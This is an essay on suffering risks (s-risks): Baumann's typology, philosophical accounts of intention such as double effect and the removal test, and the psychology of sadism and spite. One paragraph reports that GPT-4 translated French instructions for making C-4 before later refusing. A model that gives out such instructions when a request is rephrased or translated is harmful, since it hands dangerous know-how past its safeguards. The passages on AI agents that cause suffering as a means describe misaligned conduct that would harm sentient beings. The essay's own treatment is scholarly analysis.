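# Agential and incidental suffering risks: the intent criterion and its hard cases

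## Suffering risks and how they are sorted by cause

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible future events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave an early definition in 2016 as events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) still uses it. Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering defines them similarly in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) quotes Baumann's wording and adds that the rest of the future need not be bad. A future with many fortunate lives still counts if it also contains severe suffering on a vast scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, gives the example of a universe one quarter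 full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness.

For Baumann, an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, which is hard to imagine on a single planet. In *Review of the book*, a discussion of *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas (2023) picks out two developments that Baumann thinks could make it possible. Settlers might spread through the galaxy and take sentient life with them, or someone might find a way to create artificial beings cheaply that can suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether artificial minds could suffer. Factory farming is the case that writers on s-risks discuss most often. Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because it falls short of the required scale, but it serves as a small-scale model of how one might come about.

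### Baumann's three classes

Anyone who wants to prevent an s-risk needs some idea of how it would arise. Daniel named three routes in a talk: evil intent, accident and conflict. He illustrated conflict with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A man called Matt wants Greta, an uploaded copy of a human mind, to run her owner's house, and she refuses. Matt speeds up time for her, so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt wants Greta to obey and, as Daniel commented, places no value on her suffering in itself.

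*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) also has three classes, but conflict is no longer one of them. Conflict is instead one of several things that can lead agents to cause harm deliberately, and suffering without any powerful agent behind it has its own class. Baumann published the essay on 21 December 2018 and revised it in 2022. The table gives the definitions and examples from the revised text.

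| Class | Baumann's definition | Baumann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | An efficient way to reach some goal creates a lot of suffering "without anyone actively trying to cause suffering per se" | Production on the model of factory farming; experiments and simulations involving beings that can suffer; violent entertainment with sentient artificial characters |
| Agential | "an agent actively and intentionally wants to cause harm" | Sadism; hatred of another group; vengeance and excessive punishment; threats made in an escalating war |
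| Natural | Suffering occurs "without any powerful agents being involved" | Wild animals suffering on many planets |

Incidental s-risks can come from agents who do not care about the suffering they cause, or from agents who would prefer a painless alternative but will not sacrifice anything for it. Factory farming fits either description: the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to involve miserable conditions, and nobody in the industry has to want the animals to suffer. Baumann describes how new technology might cause suffering in the same way. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so artificial learners may also learn better with negative signals as well as positive ones, and a sufficiently complex learner might feel them. Someone might also run enormous numbers of simulated minds just to understand human psychology or predict what rivals would do.

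The agential examples tend to overlap. A large war would hurt the people fighting it and encourage sadism, tribal hatred and the wish for revenge. One side might then threaten the worst outcome it could devise to make the other yield. Baumann adds that narcissism, psychopathy and sadism in powerful individuals make all of this more dangerous, and cites Hitler and Stalin.

Wild animal suffering on other planets could be a natural or an incidental s-risk, depending only on how it came about. If wild animals were common on many planets and suffered there as they do on Earth, that would be a natural s-risk. Baumann would call the suffering incidental if human settlers had brought the animals with them while making those planets habitable, even though the animals might go through the same hunger, disease and predation. He worries less about natural s-risks than about the other two classes. Nobody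 has observed life beyond Earth, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

Baumann calls these scenarios "informed guesses for illustrative purposes" and allows that all of them together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. People today may be no better placed to foresee future s-risks than a medieval scholar was to foresee the atomic bomb. Baumann keeps each scenario short because vivid examples come easily to mind and so seem more typical than they are. He also divides s-risks into known and unknown, a distinction that applies within each of the three classes. In an unknown agential s-risk, for instance, future agents would have reasons for deliberate harm that nobody has yet thought of.

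If most s-risks are ones that nobody has imagined, a list of examples will not settle where a new case belongs, so new cases have to be classified by the definitions of the classes.

### What people use the classes for

Baumann meant the typology as a starting point for research. He closes the essay by asking which types account for the most expected suffering, which are tractable or neglected, what makes each type more likely or worse, which interventions work against each, and whether any work against several at once.

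DiGiovanni later organised a survey of possible causes around the three classes and used them to point out a trade-off. If humanity's descendants settled space, they could relieve natural suffering on other planets, but they would also gain the means to cause incidental and agential suffering there. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, suggests that each class may have its own risk factors, in the medical sense of conditions that make an illness more likely. Ajantaival's list includes vengeful tendencies among powerful agents, which matter most for agential s-risks, and strong incentives to ignore harm, which matter most for incidental ones. The typology has also reached people outside research through *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, though the profile estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly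 on s-risks.

### "Agential risk" in the study of existential risk

The word "agential" has another, easily confused use in the study of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that scholars in this field had studied dangerous technologies at length but had hardly looked at who might use them. Torres defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. Torres argues that a catastrophe needs both an agent and a tool, and counts it as agential whether the agent causes it on purpose ("terror") or by accident ("error").

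Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives a numerical example of error. If 500 people each have a button that would destroy the world, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. Disaster is then nearly certain. This is an agential risk in Torres's sense, but Baumann's definition would exclude a case like it because nobody wants to cause harm.

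Torres and Baumann also have different harms in mind. Torres lists negative utilitarians, who hold that morality aims at the least total suffering, among dangerous agents because some versions of their view seem to recommend ending humanity. Someone who acted on such a version would be an agential risk to human survival but would be trying to prevent suffering, whereas Baumann has in mind agents who try to cause it.

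Later work ties the term more closely to deliberate destruction. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, describes agential risks as arising when agents "willing to destroy the world" have the technology to do it, and separates these agents' goals from their motives. Torres lists four possible goals: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres argues that goals and motives vary largely independently, and the people in the earlier article illustrate this. Some ecoterrorists might want humanity extinct for the sake of the biosphere, while the eco-anarchist Ted Kaczynski had similar motives but wanted civilisation to collapse without humanity dying out. An apocalyptic believer who thinks the world must perish in order to be saved could share the ecoterrorists'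 goal without caring about the biosphere.

Baumann defines agential s-risks by the goal that someone should come to harm, but his examples are mostly motives, such as pleasure in cruelty, hatred or a desire for revenge. It helps to keep goals and motives separate, because motives he doesn't list could lead to the same goal, and a familiar motive such as hatred could lead to a different one, such as driving a group away.

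### From wanting harm to causing it intentionally

DiGiovanni credits the typology to Baumann and keeps all three classes, but words the definitions differently. DiGiovanni calls an s-risk agential if it is "intentionally caused by some intelligent being", incidental if it is a side effect of what agents do when they are "not trying to cause large amounts of suffering", and natural if it happens without the intervention of agents.

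Baumann's agential s-risk requires an agent who *wants to cause harm*, while DiGiovanni's requires one who *causes suffering intentionally*. Often the same agent does both, as a sadist does, but a general who burns the crops around a fortress to starve the garrison into surrender is a harder case. He easily fits DiGiovanni's wording, because he plans to cause the hunger. But he might be delighted if the garrison surrendered before anyone went hungry, so whether he fits Baumann's wording depends on what "wants" means.

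DiGiovanni's examples of agential s-risks reflect this broader definition. They include artificial agents that create suffering as "either an intrinsic or instrumental goal", that is, for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also include conflicts between such agents in which one does damage as a tactic, "even if none of the AIs involved intrinsically wants to cause harm". Baumann's definition of incidental s-risks, however, covers cases where nobody is trying to cause suffering *per se*, which a strict reader could take to mean "for its own sake". The starving garrison would then be incidental, which seems wrong because somebody planned the starvation. Baumann probably did not intend this reading, since he lists wartime threats of deliberate harm as agential, but the text does not rule it out.

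DiGiovanni's guide uses slavery as a historical precedent for incidental s-risks, on the ground that slaveholders generally did not intend the suffering they caused; they wanted the labour and gave the victims no moral weight. It makes an exception, in parentheses, for corporal punishment. A single institution, and even a single slaveholder in one day, could therefore produce both incidental and agential suffering.

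Rozas gives another definition, in which an incidental s-risk is the "unwanted result" of a process that benefits some agents. The phrase fits a farmer who has never thought about the animals' pain less well than one who regrets it but carries on anyway, unless "unwanted" means only that nobody wanted it.

These differences in wording matter because the sources also sort cases differently. Baumann classes indifference to suffering as incidental, whereas 80,000 Hours lists indifference towards other groups among the causes of agential s-risks. Classifications also differ for suffering that serves some further purpose. Daniel's talk described a powerful machine that cares only about making paperclips and creates suffering "for instrumental reasons", for example by running simulations of sentient beings to learn more about paperclip production. Daniel counted this as an accident. DiGiovanni's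 guide also classes simulations run for research as incidental, but it includes suffering as an instrumental goal among the agential mechanisms. These two classifications are compatible if the simulated beings' pain is a by-product of the research in one case and what the agent needs in the other, but the guide does not make this distinction.

Baumann and DiGiovanni both distinguish agential from incidental s-risks by intent, but neither says what makes suffering intended. Matt's treatment of Greta shows how much this leaves open. He does not value her suffering, and he would presumably have been content if she had obeyed at once. Yet he is counting on her months alone to break her will, so they are not a by-product of his method. Whether an s-risk that followed this pattern would be agential depends on what it means to cause suffering on purpose.

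## What it means to cause suffering on purpose

Matt's treatment of Greta falls somewhere between wanting a harm for its own sake and merely putting up with it. Philosophers usually explore this middle ground by comparing two bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes the best-known version, by the philosopher of action Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a good deal, but he thinks the military gain outweighs it.

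Both pilots' *end*, or ultimate goal, is victory. Terror Bomber kills the children in order to win, so their deaths are a *means*. For Strategic Bomber, the deaths are a *foreseen side effect*, because he expects them but they do not contribute to his plan. If a pilot hated the children and bombed the school just to see them dead, their deaths would be his end.

The bomber example is famous because of the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral philosophy. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good aim, even when causing the same harm as a means to that aim would be wrong. The doctrine is controversial, but sorting s-risks by intent doesn't require accepting it. Someone could think the two bombings are equally wrong and still agree that the pilots intend different things.

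### Bentham, Anscombe and Bratman

Jeremy Bentham drew much the same distinctions in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He called a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act, and *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely but that prospect was not one of those causes. He divided directly intentional consequences into two kinds. A consequence is *ultimately* intentional if the prospect of it alone would have been enough to move the person to act, and *mediately* intentional if it moved the person only because of what it would lead to.

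Bentham's example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king intentionally but obliquely. If he killed the king to rob the body, the death was directly but only mediately intentional. If he acted out of hatred, for the pleasure of destroying the king, it was ultimately intentional.

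Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts instead from the question "Why are you doing that?" On Anscombe's view, people act intentionally when this question, understood as asking for their reason, applies to what they do. Anscombe imagines a man pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house. He moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. He intends each of these things. If he knows about the poison but is only doing his usual job for his usual pay, poisoning them is no longer among his reasons, and Anscombe concludes that he does not poison them intentionally.

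Agents can lie about their reasons or fool themselves, so it helps to know how an intention affects conduct. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes people as planning creatures, who decide in advance what to do and then let their plans guide and coordinate their later activities. Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* draws on Bratman's work for three features of intending something. An agent who intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out other plans that would get in the way, and normally tries to do it. All three features are missing when a man merely foresees that a family will die.

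Terror Bomber shows all three features. He has to find out when the school is full and which bombs would kill the children. Bratman adds that Terror Bomber might also be considering a useful troop movement that would alarm the enemy into evacuating the children. He would then have to drop either the troop movement or the bombing plan. If the children moved to another building, he would change his target. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to solve these problems. He could order the troop movement without giving up his bombing plan, and he might well be relieved to see the children leave.

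### The removal test

The evacuation suggests a way to tell the cases apart. In the chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff observes that an action at least partly fails if an intended effect does not occur, whereas the occurrence of a side effect makes no difference to its success. One can therefore find out what part suffering plays in a plan by imagining the plan without it and asking whether the plan loses value by the agent's own standards. This removal test has two steps.

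1. Remove the suffering and let the consequences follow, so that anything the suffering would have brought about disappears too. If the plan loses nothing, the suffering was a side effect.
2. If the plan did lose value, remove the suffering again, but suppose that the agent's further goal comes about anyway. If the plan still loses value, the suffering was an end. If it doesn't, the suffering was a means.

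Suppose three generals, Ames, Bell and Cole, each besiege a fortress and burn the crops around it, and each garrison goes hungry. Utility measures how much an agent values something, and the burning itself lowers each general's utility by 2 units.

Ames burns the crops because enemy scouts hide in the tall wheat. He values a clear view at 11 and slightly dislikes the hunger this will cause in the garrison, at −1. Bell burns them to starve the garrison into surrender. He values the surrender at 11 and the hunger at −1. Cole burns them too, and he hates the garrison. He values their hunger at 6 in itself and the surrender it will bring at another 4.

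| General | The plan as it stands | Step 1: no hunger, and nothing that depends on it | Step 2: no hunger, but the garrison surrenders anyway | The hunger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 11 − 1 − 2 = 8 | 11 − 2 = 9 | Not needed | A side effect |
| Bell | 11 − 1 − 2 = 8 | −2 | 11 − 2 = 9 | A means |
| Cole | 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | An end |

The three plans are worth the same to the generals who make them, and they leave the same burnt fields and hungry soldiers. Ames and Bell even feel the same about the hunger. But Bell's plan would fail without the hunger, while Ames's would go slightly better.

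In the table, the gap between the plan as it stands and step 2 is what the hunger is worth for its own sake, which is −1 to Bell and 6 to Cole. The gap between step 2 and step 1 is what it is worth as a means, which is 11 to Bell and 4 to Cole. Cole wants the hunger both as an end and as a means, so "an end" in the last column does not mean that it has no other use.

Matt is in Bell's position. His plan needs Greta to suffer, but only to make her obey, so her suffering is his means.

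### Formal definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, reverse the removal test in their mathematical definition of intention. They suppose that the outcome would happen anyway and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this idea and illustrate it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire. He therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car.

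Both definitions compare the action the agent chose, *a*, with an alternative, *a′*. The agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a smallest possible set of outcomes *Y* for which

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *a′* with *Y* fixed as *a* would have made it.

For the generals, the alternative is to leave the crops alone, which is worth 0. If the hunger happened without the burning, Ames would get −1, which is less than the 8 he gets from his plan, so he would still burn the crops. For Bell, the hunger would lead to the surrender, giving him 11 − 1 = 10. This is more than 8, so he would no longer have a reason to burn the crops. The same is true of Cole, who would get 6 + 4 = 10. The formal definitions therefore agree with the removal test that Bell and Cole intend the hunger and Ames does not. They don't distinguish Bell from Cole, because they count both ends and means as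 intended.

The definitions use a *set* of outcomes because people can act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Considering the deaths one at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. He loses his reason to act only if both would die anyway, so the smallest set contains both deaths. The removal test handles this case without using sets, since taking away either death lowers the plan's utility by 50.

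The two approaches give different answers about a fourth general, Dunn. He burns the crops for a clear view, worth 9 to him, and the garrison's hunger gives him a little pleasure, worth 1. With the same cost of 2, his plan is also worth 8. Without the hunger it would be worth 7, so by the removal test the hunger is one of his ends. But if Dunn already had his clear view, he would leave the crops alone, because a pleasure worth 1 does not justify a cost of 2. The formal definitions therefore imply that he does not intend the hunger. Bentham's criterion gives a similar answer, since the prospect of hunger alone would not have moved Dunn to act.

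The removal test identifies what an agent *wants*, and the formal definitions identify what an agent *acts for*. These are usually the same, but Dunn enjoys the hunger without acting for it. If burning the crops meant losing only half a unit, Dunn would do it for the hunger alone.

Cole's case exposes a weakness in the formal definitions. He wants the surrender too, but he would not burn the crops if the hunger were guaranteed anyway, so the smallest set contains only the hunger and leaves out the surrender. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty using the example of a student who studies to get good grades, both because she values them in themselves and because they will bring her a job. Their definition at first implies that she does not intend to get the job. They repair it by adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, which separates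 the grades as a means from the satisfaction as an end.

Ward and colleagues correct another fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which holds that an agent who sets out to affect something intends the best result the agent considers possible. That result may depend on luck. In Ward and colleagues' example, an algorithm shows people addictive videos to keep them watching. It does best when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends people to "watch" only in this case. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

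That picture need not be accurate. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The removal test should likewise depend on what the agent believes. Even if Bell is wrong to think that hunger will make the garrison surrender, he still uses hunger as a means.

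An observer who cannot see an agent's goals can sometimes infer them by changing the situation. Ward and colleagues suggest guaranteeing an outcome in advance and checking whether the agent behaves differently. They prove that, for an agent that always acts optimally, this test gives the same answer as their main definition. They apply it to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming for the coin.

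But changing one condition to test for intent may change others. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. At face value, this implies GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model weigh harmlessness more heavily.

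### The closeness problem

Intention also depends on how finely one divides up what happens. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where hitting one man will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that, under their definition, the bystander intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies". If the model has a variable only for the death, the bystander intends the death. They think the second model fits someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision.

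Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of a fat man leading a party of explorers who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while flood water rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite, and Foot considers whether they could argue that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She finds the suggestion ridiculous, but admits that it is difficult to say when two effects are close enough to count as part of the same aim.

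Jonathan Bennett made the same point about the terror bomber. The bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over, so his plan would have worked just as well if they came back to life afterwards.

The removal test has the same problem at step 1. If the appearance of death is a consequence of death, removing the deaths also removes the terror, so the deaths are a means. If the bombs produce the appearance separately, the terror remains and the deaths are a side effect. One could rule out miracles by considering only changes the pilot could actually make. Terror Bomber has no way to frighten the enemy and spare the children, so their deaths would again be a means. But Strategic Bomber has no way to destroy the plant and spare them either, so their deaths would count as his means too. The test therefore has to allow some miracles, and someone has to decide which ones.

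Bennett's problem arises less often with suffering than with death, at least when an agent uses the suffering to put pressure on the victim. Terror Bomber needs the deaths only to appear real, but Matt needs Greta to be miserable, because what changes her mind is how the months alone feel to her. Bell's case is less clear. If the soldiers surrender because they cannot bear their hunger, he needs them to suffer, but if they surrender because they are too weak to lift their weapons, painless weakness would work just as well. Bennett's problem applies fully when the pressure is on someone else, who only has to *believe* that the victim is suffering.

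Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, sorts replies to the problem into three kinds. Some philosophers defend closeness itself and count an effect as intended if it is close enough to what the agent strictly aims at. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, looks for support in the everyday concept of intention. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, also appeals to ordinary understanding but rejects any "metaphysics of closeness", arguing that people's shared sense of what counts as doing a given action settles what someone intends. On this view, the explorers cannot redescribe their act as something other than killing the man, since anyone would recognise blowing him up as killing him.

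A test based on closeness may count too many harms as intended. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Thomas Aquinas held that people may defend themselves with lethal force as long as they do not intend to kill, and McMahan finds it plausible that this person intends only to disable the attacker. But disabling someone with a flame-thrower is about as close to killing them as bombing someone to make them seem dead, so if the bomber intends to kill, the defender does too.

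Others accept a strict notion of intention and its implications. Fitzpatrick, adapting Bennett, sets out an account on which people intend only the expected consequences that explain why they act. On this account, someone who pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley intends to put him in its path but not to hurt him, and would be delighted if he got up unharmed. The account is clear and consistent, but as McMahan notes, hardly any plan strictly requires that a person be killed or harmed, so agents could escape almost any charge of intending harm by describing their aims narrowly enough.

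Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. If so, he calls it *direct agency*, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. Terror Bomber may not strictly need anyone to die, but he means his bombs to strike the civilians, and that is what kills them. Strategic Bomber's bombs also kill children, but involving them serves no purpose of his. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because the agent treats the victims as available for his purposes.

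Quinn's definition handles the bombers well but has odd results elsewhere. McMahan points out that when a court summons someone for jury duty, it deliberately involves that person in its plans and restricts their liberty as a result. Quinn answers that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act already violates a right. Fischer and colleagues reply with a story about Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and gets Sam to leave by lying to him about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived, involved him in a plan and so contributed to his death. He therefore seems to satisfy Quinn's definition, although he is nothing like a terror bomber.

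McMahan also argues that the appeal to rights excuses some guilty people. An heir might ask a rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. If asking violates no right, Quinn cannot explain why this is worse than asking without that hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* concludes that the closeness problem still has no clear solution.

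Quinn's proposal would also change how s-risks are classified. Farmers deliberately confine animals for their own purposes, and the animals suffer from the confinement. If animals have a right against such treatment, factory farming is direct agency, like terror bombing. Baumann, however, uses factory farming as an example of incidental suffering.

### Narrow, middle and wide readings

Even when the role of suffering in a plan is clear, one still has to decide which roles make it intentional, and there are three natural options. On the *narrow* reading, agents cause suffering intentionally only if it is an end. The *middle* reading adds suffering that they use as a means. The *wide* reading also includes suffering that they foresee and accept as a side effect.

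Each reading has some support. The narrow one corresponds to what Bentham called ultimately intentional. The middle one matches his directly intentional consequences and the formal definitions, and Lawrence Masek adopts it in *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, where agents *seek* what they intend, as an end or as a means, but merely *cause* side effects. The wide reading is close to what Ward and colleagues call indirect intent, a legal notion that covers almost certain side effects. A person who blows up a plane for the insurance money, knowing that there are passengers on board, intends their deaths in this sense. (The law also has further grades of fault for people who take risks or fail to notice them.)

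Whether any of the readings sorts Baumann's examples as he does is a better test than everyday speech. Everyday speech won't settle which reading is right, partly because people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

| Example | Role of the suffering | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Baumann's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
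| Sadism, hatred, vengeance | End | Agential | Agential | Agential | Agential |
| Threats made to force an enemy to yield | Means | Incidental | Agential | Agential | Agential |
| Suffering "instrumental for information gain" | Means, if taken literally | Incidental | Agential | Agential | Incidental |
| Factory farming | Foreseen side effect | Incidental | Incidental | Agential | Incidental |

None of them matches the last column exactly. The narrow reading leaves out threats made only to force an enemy to yield. Someone who threatens a terrible outcome for that reason may be appalled by the outcome itself. To keep threats among the agential s-risks, defenders of the narrow reading would have to assume that the people who make them also want the suffering for its own sake. Some will, because war makes people hate each other, but a coldly calculated threat is just as dangerous.

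The wide reading of intent misclassifies factory farming, and many other cases with it. The agents behind Baumann's incidental s-risks often know they are causing suffering, but are indifferent to it or unwilling to make the sacrifices an alternative would require. If knowing acceptance were enough for intent, most of these risks would become agential, and the incidental class would contain little besides unforeseen suffering.

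The middle reading fits best. Its one mismatch is suffering "instrumental for information gain", where Baumann's wording may be loose. He explains that *experiments* can be useful while seriously harming their subjects, which makes the harm a side effect of the research, not a means to it. Later in the essay he calls the suffering in all his incidental examples an "unintentional byproduct". If the suffering in experiments is a byproduct, the middle reading also classes it as incidental.

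Some investigators need to cause pain to find what they are looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a dentist who probes apologetically and asks the patient to say where it hurts. The dentist uses the pain to find the bad tooth, and so causes it intentionally on the middle reading, though without malice. A vast research programme that needed its subjects' pain in this way would be an agential s-risk on the same reading, even if the researchers meant well.

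Whether violent entertainment causes suffering on purpose depends on what the audience wants. Baumann also lists it as incidental, and points out that violent games have no victims as long as the characters are fictional. If the characters turn out to be sentient, their suffering is a side effect for a player who would be just as happy with characters that feel nothing. A spectator at a gladiator fight who would feel cheated to learn that the wounds were fake wants real suffering, so the suffering is an end. Baumann's classification therefore fits the player better than the spectator.

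The middle reading also fits DiGiovanni's broader definition of agential s-risks. Its drawback is that it puts Bell and Cole in the same class, although they would react differently to an offer of surrender without hunger. Bell would accept, since it would raise the value of his plan from 8 to 9. The value of Cole's plan would fall from 8 to 2, because the hunger is most of what he wants.

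## Suffering wanted for its own sake: sadism, spite and retribution

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some circumstances. Cole's wish for the garrison to go hungry would count as sadistic under this definition. Some sadists in this sense want suffering no matter who bears it. Others want it only for their enemies, or only for people they believe deserve it. None of them has to enjoy it. A father who wants his daughter's murderer to suffer, and thinks it fair when that happens, fits this definition even if it gives him no pleasure.

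Psychologists usually treat pleasure as essential to sadism. Foulkes (2019), in *Sadism*, reviews their research and defines the trait as the enjoyment of other people's physical or psychological suffering. Some researchers also include people who are cruel for the sake of power, but Foulkes leaves them out, partly because only some definitions mention power and partly because people who say they want power may want it for the pleasure it gives them.

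The choice of definition affects how we classify torturers as well as the grieving father. A torturer who wants only pleasure would let his victim go if a pill could give him exactly the same pleasure. By the removal test, the suffering was only his means to that pleasure. Cole would refuse the pill, since it would leave the garrison well fed. Both men cause suffering intentionally on the middle reading of intent, but only Cole does on the narrow reading. Torture for pleasure would then count as incidental, which is a good reason to reject the narrow reading.

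### Sadism and spite

Wanting people to suffer is also different from wanting to thwart them. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) compares the difference to the dispute between hedonistic utilitarians, who want people to have more pleasure and less suffering, and preference utilitarians, who want people to get what they want. Sadism is roughly the reverse of the hedonistic aim, and spite is the reverse of the preference utilitarian one.

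A judge who wants a repentant murderer to suffer is a sadist in Buhler's sense, but he isn't spiteful if the murderer also wants to suffer in order to atone, because he isn't frustrating the murderer's wishes. Someone who burns a dead rival's last manuscript just because the rival wanted it published is spiteful but not sadistic, since the rival will never know. A man going through a divorce may be both if he wants his wife to lose the house because she wants it, also wants her to be miserable, and would want either one without the other.

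Buhler describes a person who eats more meat than usual in front of a vegetarian in order to enjoy how much it upsets them. The person would not have got what they wanted if the vegetarian had only shrugged, so the upset is the end and going against the vegetarian's wishes is a means to it. Strictly speaking, this is sadism and not spite, but Buhler stretches the definition of spite to cover it. He suspects that most spiteful-looking behaviour is like this, since people rarely cross someone without caring how they will react.

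Pure spite is hard to classify as agential or incidental. An agent that wrecked people's plans for the sake of wrecking them would cause a lot of suffering, but only as a side effect, so the suffering would be incidental on the middle reading. Yet such an agent fits Baumann's phrase "wants to cause harm" quite well. The problem is limited, because nearly every creature that can suffer wants not to be in pain, and the only way to frustrate that desire is to cause it pain. A spiteful agent who hurt people for this reason would need them to suffer, and would cause their suffering on purpose.

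Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to seriously harm others is rare in humans, that spite towards particular groups is more widespread, and that vengefulness is ubiquitous.

### Bugs, white noise and the dark traits

Psychologists have studied three unpleasant personality traits together as the "Dark Triad". Narcissists are self-important, Machiavellians manipulate and exploit people, and psychopaths lack empathy and behave antisocially. People have these traits to different degrees, and *What is malevolence?* warns that overlooking this makes highly malevolent people harder to recognise. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) investigated whether everyday sadism should be added as a fourth trait.

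In their first study, they offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a loud crunching sound. Three live pill bugs sat beside it in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. Students who chose to kill the bugs had to drop them in and force down the lid. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none were harmed.

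About 27 percent of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27 percent chose to help. Each additional standard deviation on a ten-item sadism questionnaire roughly doubled the odds that a student chose killing, after controlling for the Dark Triad, gender and fear of bugs. Students with high sadism scores reported more pleasure if they had killed bugs than if they had chosen something else. Among students with low scores, the choice made no difference to their pleasure.

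The estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio for one point on the sadism scale was 3.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.09 (almost no effect) to 10.76 (a very large effect). Without the adjustment for gender and fear of bugs, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The second study gave another 71 students what looked like a chance to hurt a person. They played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent who was supposedly in another room. Before each round, both players set the volume of a blast of white noise, from 0 to 90 decibels, and the winner could deliver it to the loser. The opponent's volume was always set to 0, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. In one version, they could deliver the blast at once, while in the other they first had to count how often a certain letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense text.

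When students did not have to work to blast the opponent with noise, psychopathy predicted the strength of the noise (r = 0.62) about as well as sadism did (r = 0.57), and narcissism predicted it too. Students with higher sadism scores also tended to turn up the volume once they saw that the opponent would not fight back. When students had to work for each blast, sadism still predicted how often they did so (r = 0.40). The correlation for psychopathy was only 0.22 and not significant, and those for narcissism and Machiavellianism were close to zero.

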